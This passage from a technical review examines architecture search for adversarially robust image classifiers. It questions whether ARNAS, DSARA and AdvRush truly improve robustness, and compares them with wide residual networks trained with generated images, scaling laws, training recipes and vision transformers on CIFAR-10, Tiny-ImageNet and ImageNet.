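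The 18-billion-FLOP AdvRush network matches ARNAS's AutoAttack accuracy to within a hundredth of a point but uses 14 times the computation. It has about three points higher accuracy than the original AdvRush network after nearly five doublings of FLOPs, an average gain of 0.6 to 0.7 points per doubling. At that rate, ARNAS's extra computation would explain less than a point of its 3.4-point lead over the original AdvRush network.

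That estimate conflicts with the result for the wide DARTS network, which seemed to gain almost four points under PGD-20 from one doubling. The first doubling of a small network may help much more than later ones, and the training recipes differ in both comparisons. If ARNAS does reach 52.66% with 1.27 billion FLOPs, it is unusually efficient, and an independent re-test would be more valuable.

ARNAS is not among these enlarged networks, and Yang and colleagues did not re-test it. They did test LRNAS, a differentiable search from the same group, on NAS-RobBench-201. LRNAS found a network with 72.9% clean accuracy and 44.3% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 77.1% and 47.1% for random search. The two methods differ, so this result doesn't settle how ARNAS would do, but it gives no reason to expect ARNAS's success to carry over. ARNAS's lead on CIFAR-10 appears to rest on its developers' own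 measurements.

### The same results in the DSARA and ARNAS papers

Even those measurements seem to come from one network. DSARA and ARNAS search with different budgets and for different numbers of epochs, yet the papers report the same parameter count, FLOPs and 12 accuracies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

The ARNAS and DSARA papers most likely report the same trained network. Two different searches could conceivably return the same cells, but training those cells twice from different random weights would almost never produce 12 accuracies that agree to two decimals, because classifying one more CIFAR-10 test image correctly raises accuracy by 0.01 points. If the network is the same, its accuracy isn't separate evidence for both search methods, and readers can't tell from the papers which method found it. The ARNAS paper does not cite the DSARA paper.

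### Moving the network to other datasets

The two papers give different results for their own network only on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64 images and 500 training images per class. Ou and colleagues trained the architecture found on CIFAR-10 again on this dataset and compared it with P-DARTS and a wide residual network:

| Network | Paper | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
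|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | both | 52.10% | 27.82% | 24.83% |
| P-DARTS | DSARA | 42.35% | 19.74% | 17.27% |
| P-DARTS | ARNAS | 45.94% | 24.36% | 22.74% |
| DSARA | DSARA | 40.62% | 18.99% | 17.61% |
| ARNAS | ARNAS | 54.18% | 50.00% | 21.49% |

In 2022, Ou and colleagues concluded from their results that architectures searched on CIFAR-10 "cannot transfer well" to Tiny-ImageNet under adversarial training. In 2024, Ou and colleagues concluded that their network breaks the "traditional prejudice" against searched architectures on harder tasks. They kept this claim in the abstract of the version published at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

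If the architecture is the same, the training or testing must have changed. Both papers give learning rates for the other three datasets but not for Tiny-ImageNet, and the ARNAS paper doesn't mention the earlier result. The P-DARTS figures also changed on Tiny-ImageNet and SVHN. The newer figures match those from the original AdvRush experiments, so Ou and colleagues probably took them from there.

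Even taken at face value, the 2024 results are weak evidence of successful transfer. Under PGD-20, ARNAS is 3.3 points behind WRN-34-12 and 1.3 points behind P-DARTS. It leads only on clean images and under FGSM, the weakest attack in the comparison.

ARNAS loses only 4 points of accuracy to FGSM but another 28.5 when the attack takes 20 steps. For the other networks in the table, the difference between the two attacks is 1 to 3 points. ABanditNAS-10 had a similar gap of 31 points on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack then removed most of its remaining accuracy. Gradient masking could cause such a gap. So could training with too weak an attack, since a network can learn to resist FGSM without resisting PGD. Ou and colleagues report no AutoAttack result on Tiny-ImageNet, so ARNAS's robust accuracy there may be below 21.49%.

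Other networks show the same pattern as ARNAS. Feng and colleagues report that their network has 53.92% clean accuracy, 32.81% under FGSM and 15.72% under PGD-20, again below P-DARTS under the stronger attack. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, TRNAS had 42.54% accuracy under FGSM and 18.48% under PGD-20, and SWAP, which searches for clean accuracy, had 40.85% and 11.88%. RoBoT, which also searches for clean accuracy, had 23.93% and 18.17%, a much narrower gap. The problem therefore seems to affect only some training runs, and it may depend more on how groups train on this dataset than on any one search.

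ARNAS looks better on the smaller datasets, but its lead depends on which paper the baseline figures come from. In the ARNAS paper, it has 58.18% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 29.54% under PGD-20, compared with 58.41% and 25.83% for P-DARTS. Feng and colleagues list the same clean accuracy for P-DARTS but 29.11% under PGD-20, which would reduce the lead from 3.7 points to 0.4. AdvRush, which the ARNAS paper leaves out of this comparison, had 58.73% and 30.15% in its original experiments. On SVHN, ARNAS has 92.02% under PGD-20, ahead of P-DARTS in both papers.

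### Searched and hand-designed networks on larger tasks

The "prejudice" goes back to Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *On Adversarial Robustness*. They compared hand-designed networks with networks from searches for clean accuracy on four datasets, one of which, Flowers-102, contains 102 kinds of flower. All the networks had ordinary training, and the attacks had a budget of 8/255. The best robust accuracy in each group was:

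| Dataset | Hand-designed, FGSM | Searched, FGSM | Hand-designed, 10-step PGD | Searched, 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.5% | 66.1% | 26.2% | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.9% | 34.9% | 7.4% | 3.1% |
| Flowers-102 | 72.2% | 64.5% | 27.6% | 19.3% |
| ImageNet (correct class in the top five) | 61.9% | 59.6% | 10.5% | 6.5% |

They conclude that searched networks are more robust on small datasets and simple tasks but fall behind as the tasks grow. This pattern appears only under the two single-step attacks they used, FGSM and a variant called F-FGSM. Under PGD, the best hand-designed network is the most robust on every dataset, including CIFAR-10.

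On ImageNet, the conclusion also depends on which networks are compared. DenseNet-169 is the most accurate hand-designed network under both attacks, but the average accuracy under FGSM is 46% for the five hand-designed networks and 55% for the six searched ones. The table leaves out EfficientNet, a family built by enlarging a searched network. Devaguptapu and colleagues tested the family separately, and its best member reached 17.0% accuracy under PGD, well above DenseNet-169.

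Some of the PGD results are surprisingly high for networks without adversarial training. ResNet-18 kept 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas the seven ordinarily trained architectures that Dong and colleagues tested kept less than 2% under 10-step PGD. The attack may have been weaker than its settings suggest.

Devaguptapu and colleagues also tested whether the DARTS search space or the search itself caused the low robustness on CIFAR-10. They built 20-cell networks from randomly chosen cells in the space and gave them ordinary training. Over four runs, these networks averaged 14.5% accuracy under PGD, with a spread of 4.7 points, compared with 7.1% to 9.8% for the DARTS, P-DARTS and PC-DARTS networks. Combining several smaller random networks raised the average to 21.7% and reduced the spread to 0.35 points. The researchers infer that the search space is not the source of the weakness. But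 clean accuracy fell from 97% for the searched networks to 95.6% for the random ones and 93.8% for the combinations, so the gain looks at least partly like the familiar trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

These results don't show how the architectures would compare after adversarial training. On NAS-RobBench-201, an architecture's PGD accuracy after ordinary training predicted its PGD accuracy after adversarial training poorly. The Tiny-ImageNet results in the DSARA and ARNAS papers therefore can't confirm or refute the findings of Devaguptapu and colleagues.

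Feng and colleagues give a more relevant comparison, with adversarial training on the full ImageNet dataset. To save time, they used a fast version of adversarial training for only 30 epochs:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 47.38% | 8.88% | 7.91% |
| DenseNet-121 | 44.13% | 3.74% | 3.72% |
| DARTS | 50.58% | 10.07% | 8.53% |
| P-DARTS | 51.56% | 10.18% | 8.77% |
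| RACL | 51.59% | 10.49% | 8.99% |
| DSRNA | 43.32% | 7.88% | 6.47% |
| Feng and colleagues | 52.71% | 11.96% | 10.38% |

Here most of the searched networks beat both hand-designed ones on clean images and under attack, which is the opposite of the earlier finding. But the hand-designed networks are small and old, and the training is short. On Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-34-12 was more robust than P-DARTS in both papers by Ou and colleagues, but it has roughly 20 times as many parameters. A comparison on a large task can favor either searched or hand-designed networks, depending on how large a hand-designed network the researchers choose.

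## How much architecture matters beside data, size and training

ARNAS reaches 52.66% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 3.4 points more than AdvRush. The most robust network on RobustBench reaches 73.71% at the same perturbation budget. It is a wide residual network, a type of design from 2016, and did not come from an architecture search.

### The current leaders

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on each network and ranks the networks by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack produces. These are the top five for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

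| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Generated training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million |
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% | 300 million |
| WRN-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 300 million |
| RaWRN-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million |
| WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 50 million |

The generated images come from diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from pictures and can then produce new pictures from pure noise. The models used for these results were trained only on CIFAR-10, so they required no additional photographs.

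The first and third networks come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Training the first took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The final training of ARNAS took less than $10^{18}$, estimated roughly from the number of forward and backward passes.

No model has clearly beaten the leader since. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* found that the list had no CIFAR-10 model newer than 2024. Two papers from June 2026 report higher figures, but both use defences that standard attacks don't test well.

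Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, add random noise to each image and then smooth it repeatedly with a filter that preserves edges. They report 74.32% under AutoAttack for a WRN-82-12 with this preprocessing. This falls to 73.00%, below the leader, when AutoAttack averages its gradients over the random noise. Clean accuracy is only 90.12%. They suspect that gradient masking explains part of the gain at larger budgets. RobustBench doesn't accept defences that rely on randomness when they classify an image.

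Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaces the last layer of the leading network with one that measures distances to a typical example of each class. This raises robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowers clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. But the new layer obstructs gradients, so Wang's test relies partly on attacks against substitute models. An attack adapted to the new layer might lower the robust score, as one did for MeanSparse, an operation added to the same network after training. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under standard AutoAttack and 73.10% under the adapted attack.

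### How robustness grows with compute

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of wide residual network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. They fitted the loss with

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E ,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. In the fit, $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the generated images.

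Training takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ operations, roughly 1,300 times the $6ND$ for a language model. Attacking each image in ten steps multiplies the computation by nine. Most of the remaining factor of 145 comes from convolution, which applies each weight at many positions in the image.

For a fixed amount of compute, the fitted loss is lowest when $N$ and $D$ grow at nearly the same rate. Ten times the compute should go into a network about three times as large and about 3.3 times as many images. By this rule, the previous leader, WRN-70-16, was too large for the number of images it saw. Bartoldson and colleagues trained smaller networks with the same compute. Stalder and colleagues list the result for the middle one, and the last image count follows from the formula:

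| Network | Parameters | Images seen in training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-12 | 178 million | 150 million | 93.04% | 71.41% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | about 340 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |

The smallest network is at least as robust as the largest, with less than a third of the parameters. Some of the gain over WRN-70-16 may come from better generated images, and some from a deeper and narrower shape. Still, the table shows a problem with comparing architectures after a fixed number of epochs, as searches for robust architectures do. A smaller network uses less compute per epoch, and it might match a larger one if the saved compute were used to train it on more images.

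The fitted law also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this limit by showing people the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90.5%. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%.

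This weakens the argument that CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart for perfect robustness at 8/255. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured distances only between images in the dataset, but an attack can apparently produce convincing images of another class that are not in the dataset. The evidence is limited, since the three human judges were members of the research team and the images are tiny. In any case, current methods are far from the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times what they used, and they call for better training algorithms and architectures instead of more scale.

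### Changing one thing at a time

The comparisons below hold the network fixed, except in the row on size and the last row, which gives the gain from search. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 unless the row names another test:

| Change | Setting | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add extra photographs | WRN-70-16 | 85.29% → 91.10% | 57.14% → 65.87% |
| Use 20 million generated images instead of 1 million, and train three times as long | WRN-28-10 | 91.43% → 92.44% | 63.96% → 67.31% |
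| Enlarge the network from PreActResNet-18 to WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated images | 87.35% → 88.74% | 58.50% → 66.10% |
| Average the weights | WRN-34-R, extra photographs | 90.56% → 91.23% | 61.56% → 62.54% |
| Match features to those of a diffusion model | WRN-34-10, no added images | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% |
| Stop training early | Wide DARTS network, PGD-20 | 86.76% → 86.55% | 49.44% → 54.23% |
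| Replace ReLU with SiLU | ResNet-50, ImageNet at 4/255, PGD with 200 steps | 68.8% → 69.7% | 33.0% → 42.3% |
| Replace AdvRush with ARNAS | Twice the FLOPs | 85.59% → 85.92% | 49.28% → 52.66% |

Every change except early stopping raises both accuracies, and only the last change involves a search. Each of the first, third and fourth rows compares RobustBench entries from a single paper.

Adversarially trained networks do much better on their training images than on new ones, and training on more images narrows this gap. Adding photographs raised the same network's clean accuracy by 5.8 points and its robust accuracy by 8.7. Generated images can have a similar effect, although the generator was trained on only the original 50,000 photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network entirely on generated images, and it reached 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

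In these results, increasing network size improves robust accuracy much more than clean accuracy. With 100 million generated images, moving from PreActResNet-18 to WRN-28-10 adds 4.9 points of robust accuracy but almost no clean accuracy. Moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 adds another 2.7 points of robust accuracy and 1.2 points of clean accuracy. A larger network can fit more of the attacked images, which are harder to fit than clean ones.

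**Early stopping.** Robust overfitting is a fall in accuracy on attacked test images late in training, while the training loss keeps improving and clean accuracy stays stable. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) credits this observation to Rice and colleagues (2020). Early stopping keeps the weights from before the fall. Clean accuracy doesn't reflect the fall, so choosing the stopping point requires attacks on held-out images. The table compares the end of training with the best point before it for the wide DARTS network of Huang, Wang and colleagues.

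Generated images largely remove the need to stop training early. With 1 million generated images, training WRN-28-10 for 800 epochs instead of 400 raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points and robust accuracy by 0.6. Huang, Chen and Lin consider training on generated images the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far.

**Weight averaging.** Training leaves the weights jumping around a good solution, because each step uses only one batch. A running average smooths out these jumps:

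$$\bar\omega \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\omega + (1-\tau)\,\omega .$$

The network uses the averaged weights $\bar\omega$ when it classifies images. With $\tau$ = 0.995, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the influence of any one step halves after about 140 more steps. Averaging adds almost no computation.

Huang, Chen and Lin also use the diffusion model itself, adding a loss that pushes the classifier's internal features for an attacked image towards the diffusion model's features for the same image. This raised clean accuracy by 4.6 points and robust accuracy by 2.4 points without any generated images.

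**Smoother activation functions.** An activation function is the nonlinear step after a layer. The usual one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. SiLU, which multiplies its input $x$ by $1/(1+e^{-x})$, has a similar shape without the jump. Xie, Tan and colleagues argue in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) that the jump harms both steps of adversarial training, the attack and the weight update, because each follows gradients.

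One experiment kept ReLU in the network and used a smooth slope only when computing gradients. Using smooth gradients for the attack raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.5, as stronger training attacks often do. Using them for the weight updates raised robust accuracy by 2.8 points and clean accuracy by 0.6. Using them for both raised robust accuracy by 3.9 points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Replacing ReLU completely with a smooth activation function worked better still, and SiLU did best.

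The gain of 9.3 points may not carry over to the networks in robust searches, because Xie and colleagues trained on ImageNet with a single-step attack, which depends heavily on one gradient. But an activation function is part of the architecture, and DARTS uses ReLU in all its convolutions, so a search in the DARTS space can't find this improvement.

### The same comparisons at the size of ARNAS

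Large networks and small searched ones have different purposes, so the leaders are not the fairest comparison for ARNAS. Two smaller networks are closer to it in size:

| Network | Parameters | Training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARNAS | 4.5 million | CIFAR-10 | 85.92% | 52.66% |
| ResNet-18, better augmentation | 11.2 million | CIFAR-10 | 85.71% | 52.48% |
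| WRN-28-4 | 6 million | CIFAR-10 and 1 million generated | 87.44% | 58.28% |

The ResNet-18 on RobustBench comes from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), which improves the data augmentation used in adversarial training. In Ou and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-18 reached only 43.22% accuracy under AutoAttack. A better training method therefore closed all but 0.2 points of the gap between ResNet-18 and ARNAS, and ResNet-18 uses about half as many FLOPs.

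Stalder and colleagues trained the WRN-28-4 as a baseline, without their noise and filter. It beats ARNAS by 1.5 percentage points on clean images and 5.6 points under attack. If it uses as many FLOPs per parameter as larger wide residual networks, it needs about 0.9 billion FLOPs, compared with 1.27 billion for ARNAS. So even at this size, a million generated images and 400 epochs of training improved an ordinary network more than search improved ARNAS.

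These comparisons show only that the gain from search is smaller than the gain from a better training recipe. They don't show that ARNAS's architecture is poor, since it would probably improve with the same training too.

### Design rules at equal compute

The best case for architecture comes from designs that outperform others with the same compute. The rules of Huang, Lu and colleagues came from more than 1,000 sampled networks, and they produced the RobustResNet family. The table compares that family and other designs with networks of similar cost or the same nominal size, in order of increasing training data:

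| Design | Compared with | Added training images | Gain in clean accuracy | Gain in AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustResNet, 5.1 billion FLOPs | Enlarged AdvRush, 5.0 billion | none | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| WRN-34-R, 19.1 billion FLOPs | WRN-46-14, 18.6 billion | none | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| RobustResNet-A4, about 40 billion FLOPs | WRN-70-16, about 40 billion | extra photographs | +0.5 | −0.1 |
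| RaWRN-70-16 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | +0.0 | +0.4 |

RaWRN-70-16 applies the design rules of Peng, Xu and colleagues to WRN-70-16. Huang, Chen and Lin list both networks as trained with the same 50 million generated images for 2,000 epochs, which makes this the cleanest comparison at scale. RaWRN-70-16 gains 0.4 points, which is only slightly more than one standard error if the two networks classify a tenth of the test images differently. It does worse than WRN-70-16 under an attack that limits the Euclidean size of the change to the image, with 68.7% accuracy against 69.8%.

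The gains appear to shrink as the data grows, but the rows differ in too many other ways to establish a trend. The RobustResNet-A4 and the WRN-70-16 it is compared with come from different groups, and a stronger training recipe for the WRN-70-16 could hide a real advantage of the RobustResNet-A4. In the table, a good design adds at most 1.5 points, while extra images add several.

Networks that use similar amounts of compute can differ widely in accuracy when only one is trained with generated images. AdvRush, enlarged to 41.8 billion FLOPs and trained without generated images, had 86.1% clean accuracy and 53.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. WRN-70-16, which uses about as many FLOPs but was trained with 50 million generated images, had 93.3% and 70.7%.

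### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Cell-based searches compare arrangements of similar operations. Switching to a vision transformer (ViT) is a much larger change. A ViT cuts the image into patches, and in each layer every patch can use information from all the others. A convolution uses only a small neighbourhood, which suits photographs but limits what the layer can compute.

With little data, convolutional networks do better than transformers. Among the 20 architectures that Liu, Tang and colleagues adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, a ResNet had 87.9% clean accuracy and 45.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a ViT had 78.8% and 38.0%.

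With 50 million generated images, the order reverses. Huang, Chen and Lin report that ViT-B/2, a transformer with patches of 2×2 pixels, reaches 94.35% clean accuracy and 71.31% under AutoAttack, while WRN-70-16 reaches 93.25% and 70.69%. The transformer has about 86 million parameters, a third as many as WRN-70-16, so its lead doesn't come from size. Matching its features to the diffusion model's raises its scores to 95.13% and 72.03%, which is 1.5 points above the RobustBench leader on clean images and 1.7 points below it under attack.

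The reversal probably occurs because convolutions have a built-in bias toward local patterns, while transformers have to learn which patches matter. An architecture search on 50,000 images could therefore reject designs that would do best with more data.

On ImageNet, Huang, Chen and Lin compared the same two architectures with and without 4 million generated images. One is ViT-B/16, and the other is ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network that borrows several design choices from transformers. Both started from weights pretrained on unlabelled images, and the attacks had a budget of 4/255:

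| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated images | ConvNeXt-B | 71.9% | 49.4% |
| No generated images | ViT-B/16 | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Generated images | ConvNeXt-B | 74.4% | 54.3% |
| Generated images | ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 54.9% |
| Generated images and feature matching | ConvNeXt-B | 76.3% | 56.4% |
| Generated images and feature matching | ViT-B/16 | 76.9% | 55.5% |

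Training on generated images shrinks the transformer's lead from 1.8 to 0.3 points on clean images and from 2.2 to 0.5 under attack. Adding feature matching makes ConvNeXt-B the more robust of the two. This comparison is the most direct evidence that more data can reduce the effect of architecture, though it covers only one pair of networks.

The choice between a transformer and a convolutional network matters more for attacks that the training did not include. Under an attack limited by Euclidean distance, ViT-B/16 led ConvNeXt-B by 13 points when trained without generated images and by 7 points when trained with them. Liu, Tang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 when they counted an image as correct only if the network withstood attacks under three distance measures. The best transformer, PVTv2, scored 33.5%, compared with 14.3% for the ResNet that beat it under AutoAttack.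 Robust searches that use only attacks with a per-pixel limit can't select for this advantage.

### Searches among larger networks

Some searches do work with networks of this size. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) starts from large residual networks, including WRN-70-16, and uses reinforcement learning to decide how much depth and width to keep in each stage, under compute budgets of 5 to 40 billion FLOPs. The paper reports higher robust accuracy than RobustResNet, which applies the same rules to every dataset and attack. For AutoAttack, the search cuts the first two stages less and the last stage more, consistent with the earlier evidence for a small last stage.

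The reward for each candidate comes from only 256 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, twice the largest gain from design in the table above. Reinforcement learning can average out some of this noise over many candidates, but small differences between good designs remain hard to detect.

More recent work has mostly focused instead on devices with limited computing power. ProARD, the 2025 method of Mousavi and colleagues, is designed for them, and *HERCULES*, a 2026 survey, also stresses efficiency on them. Users of these devices can't simply choose a larger network, so improving the architecture without adding computation matters more than it does on RobustBench. Generated images remain useful because they add computation during training but not when the finished network runs.
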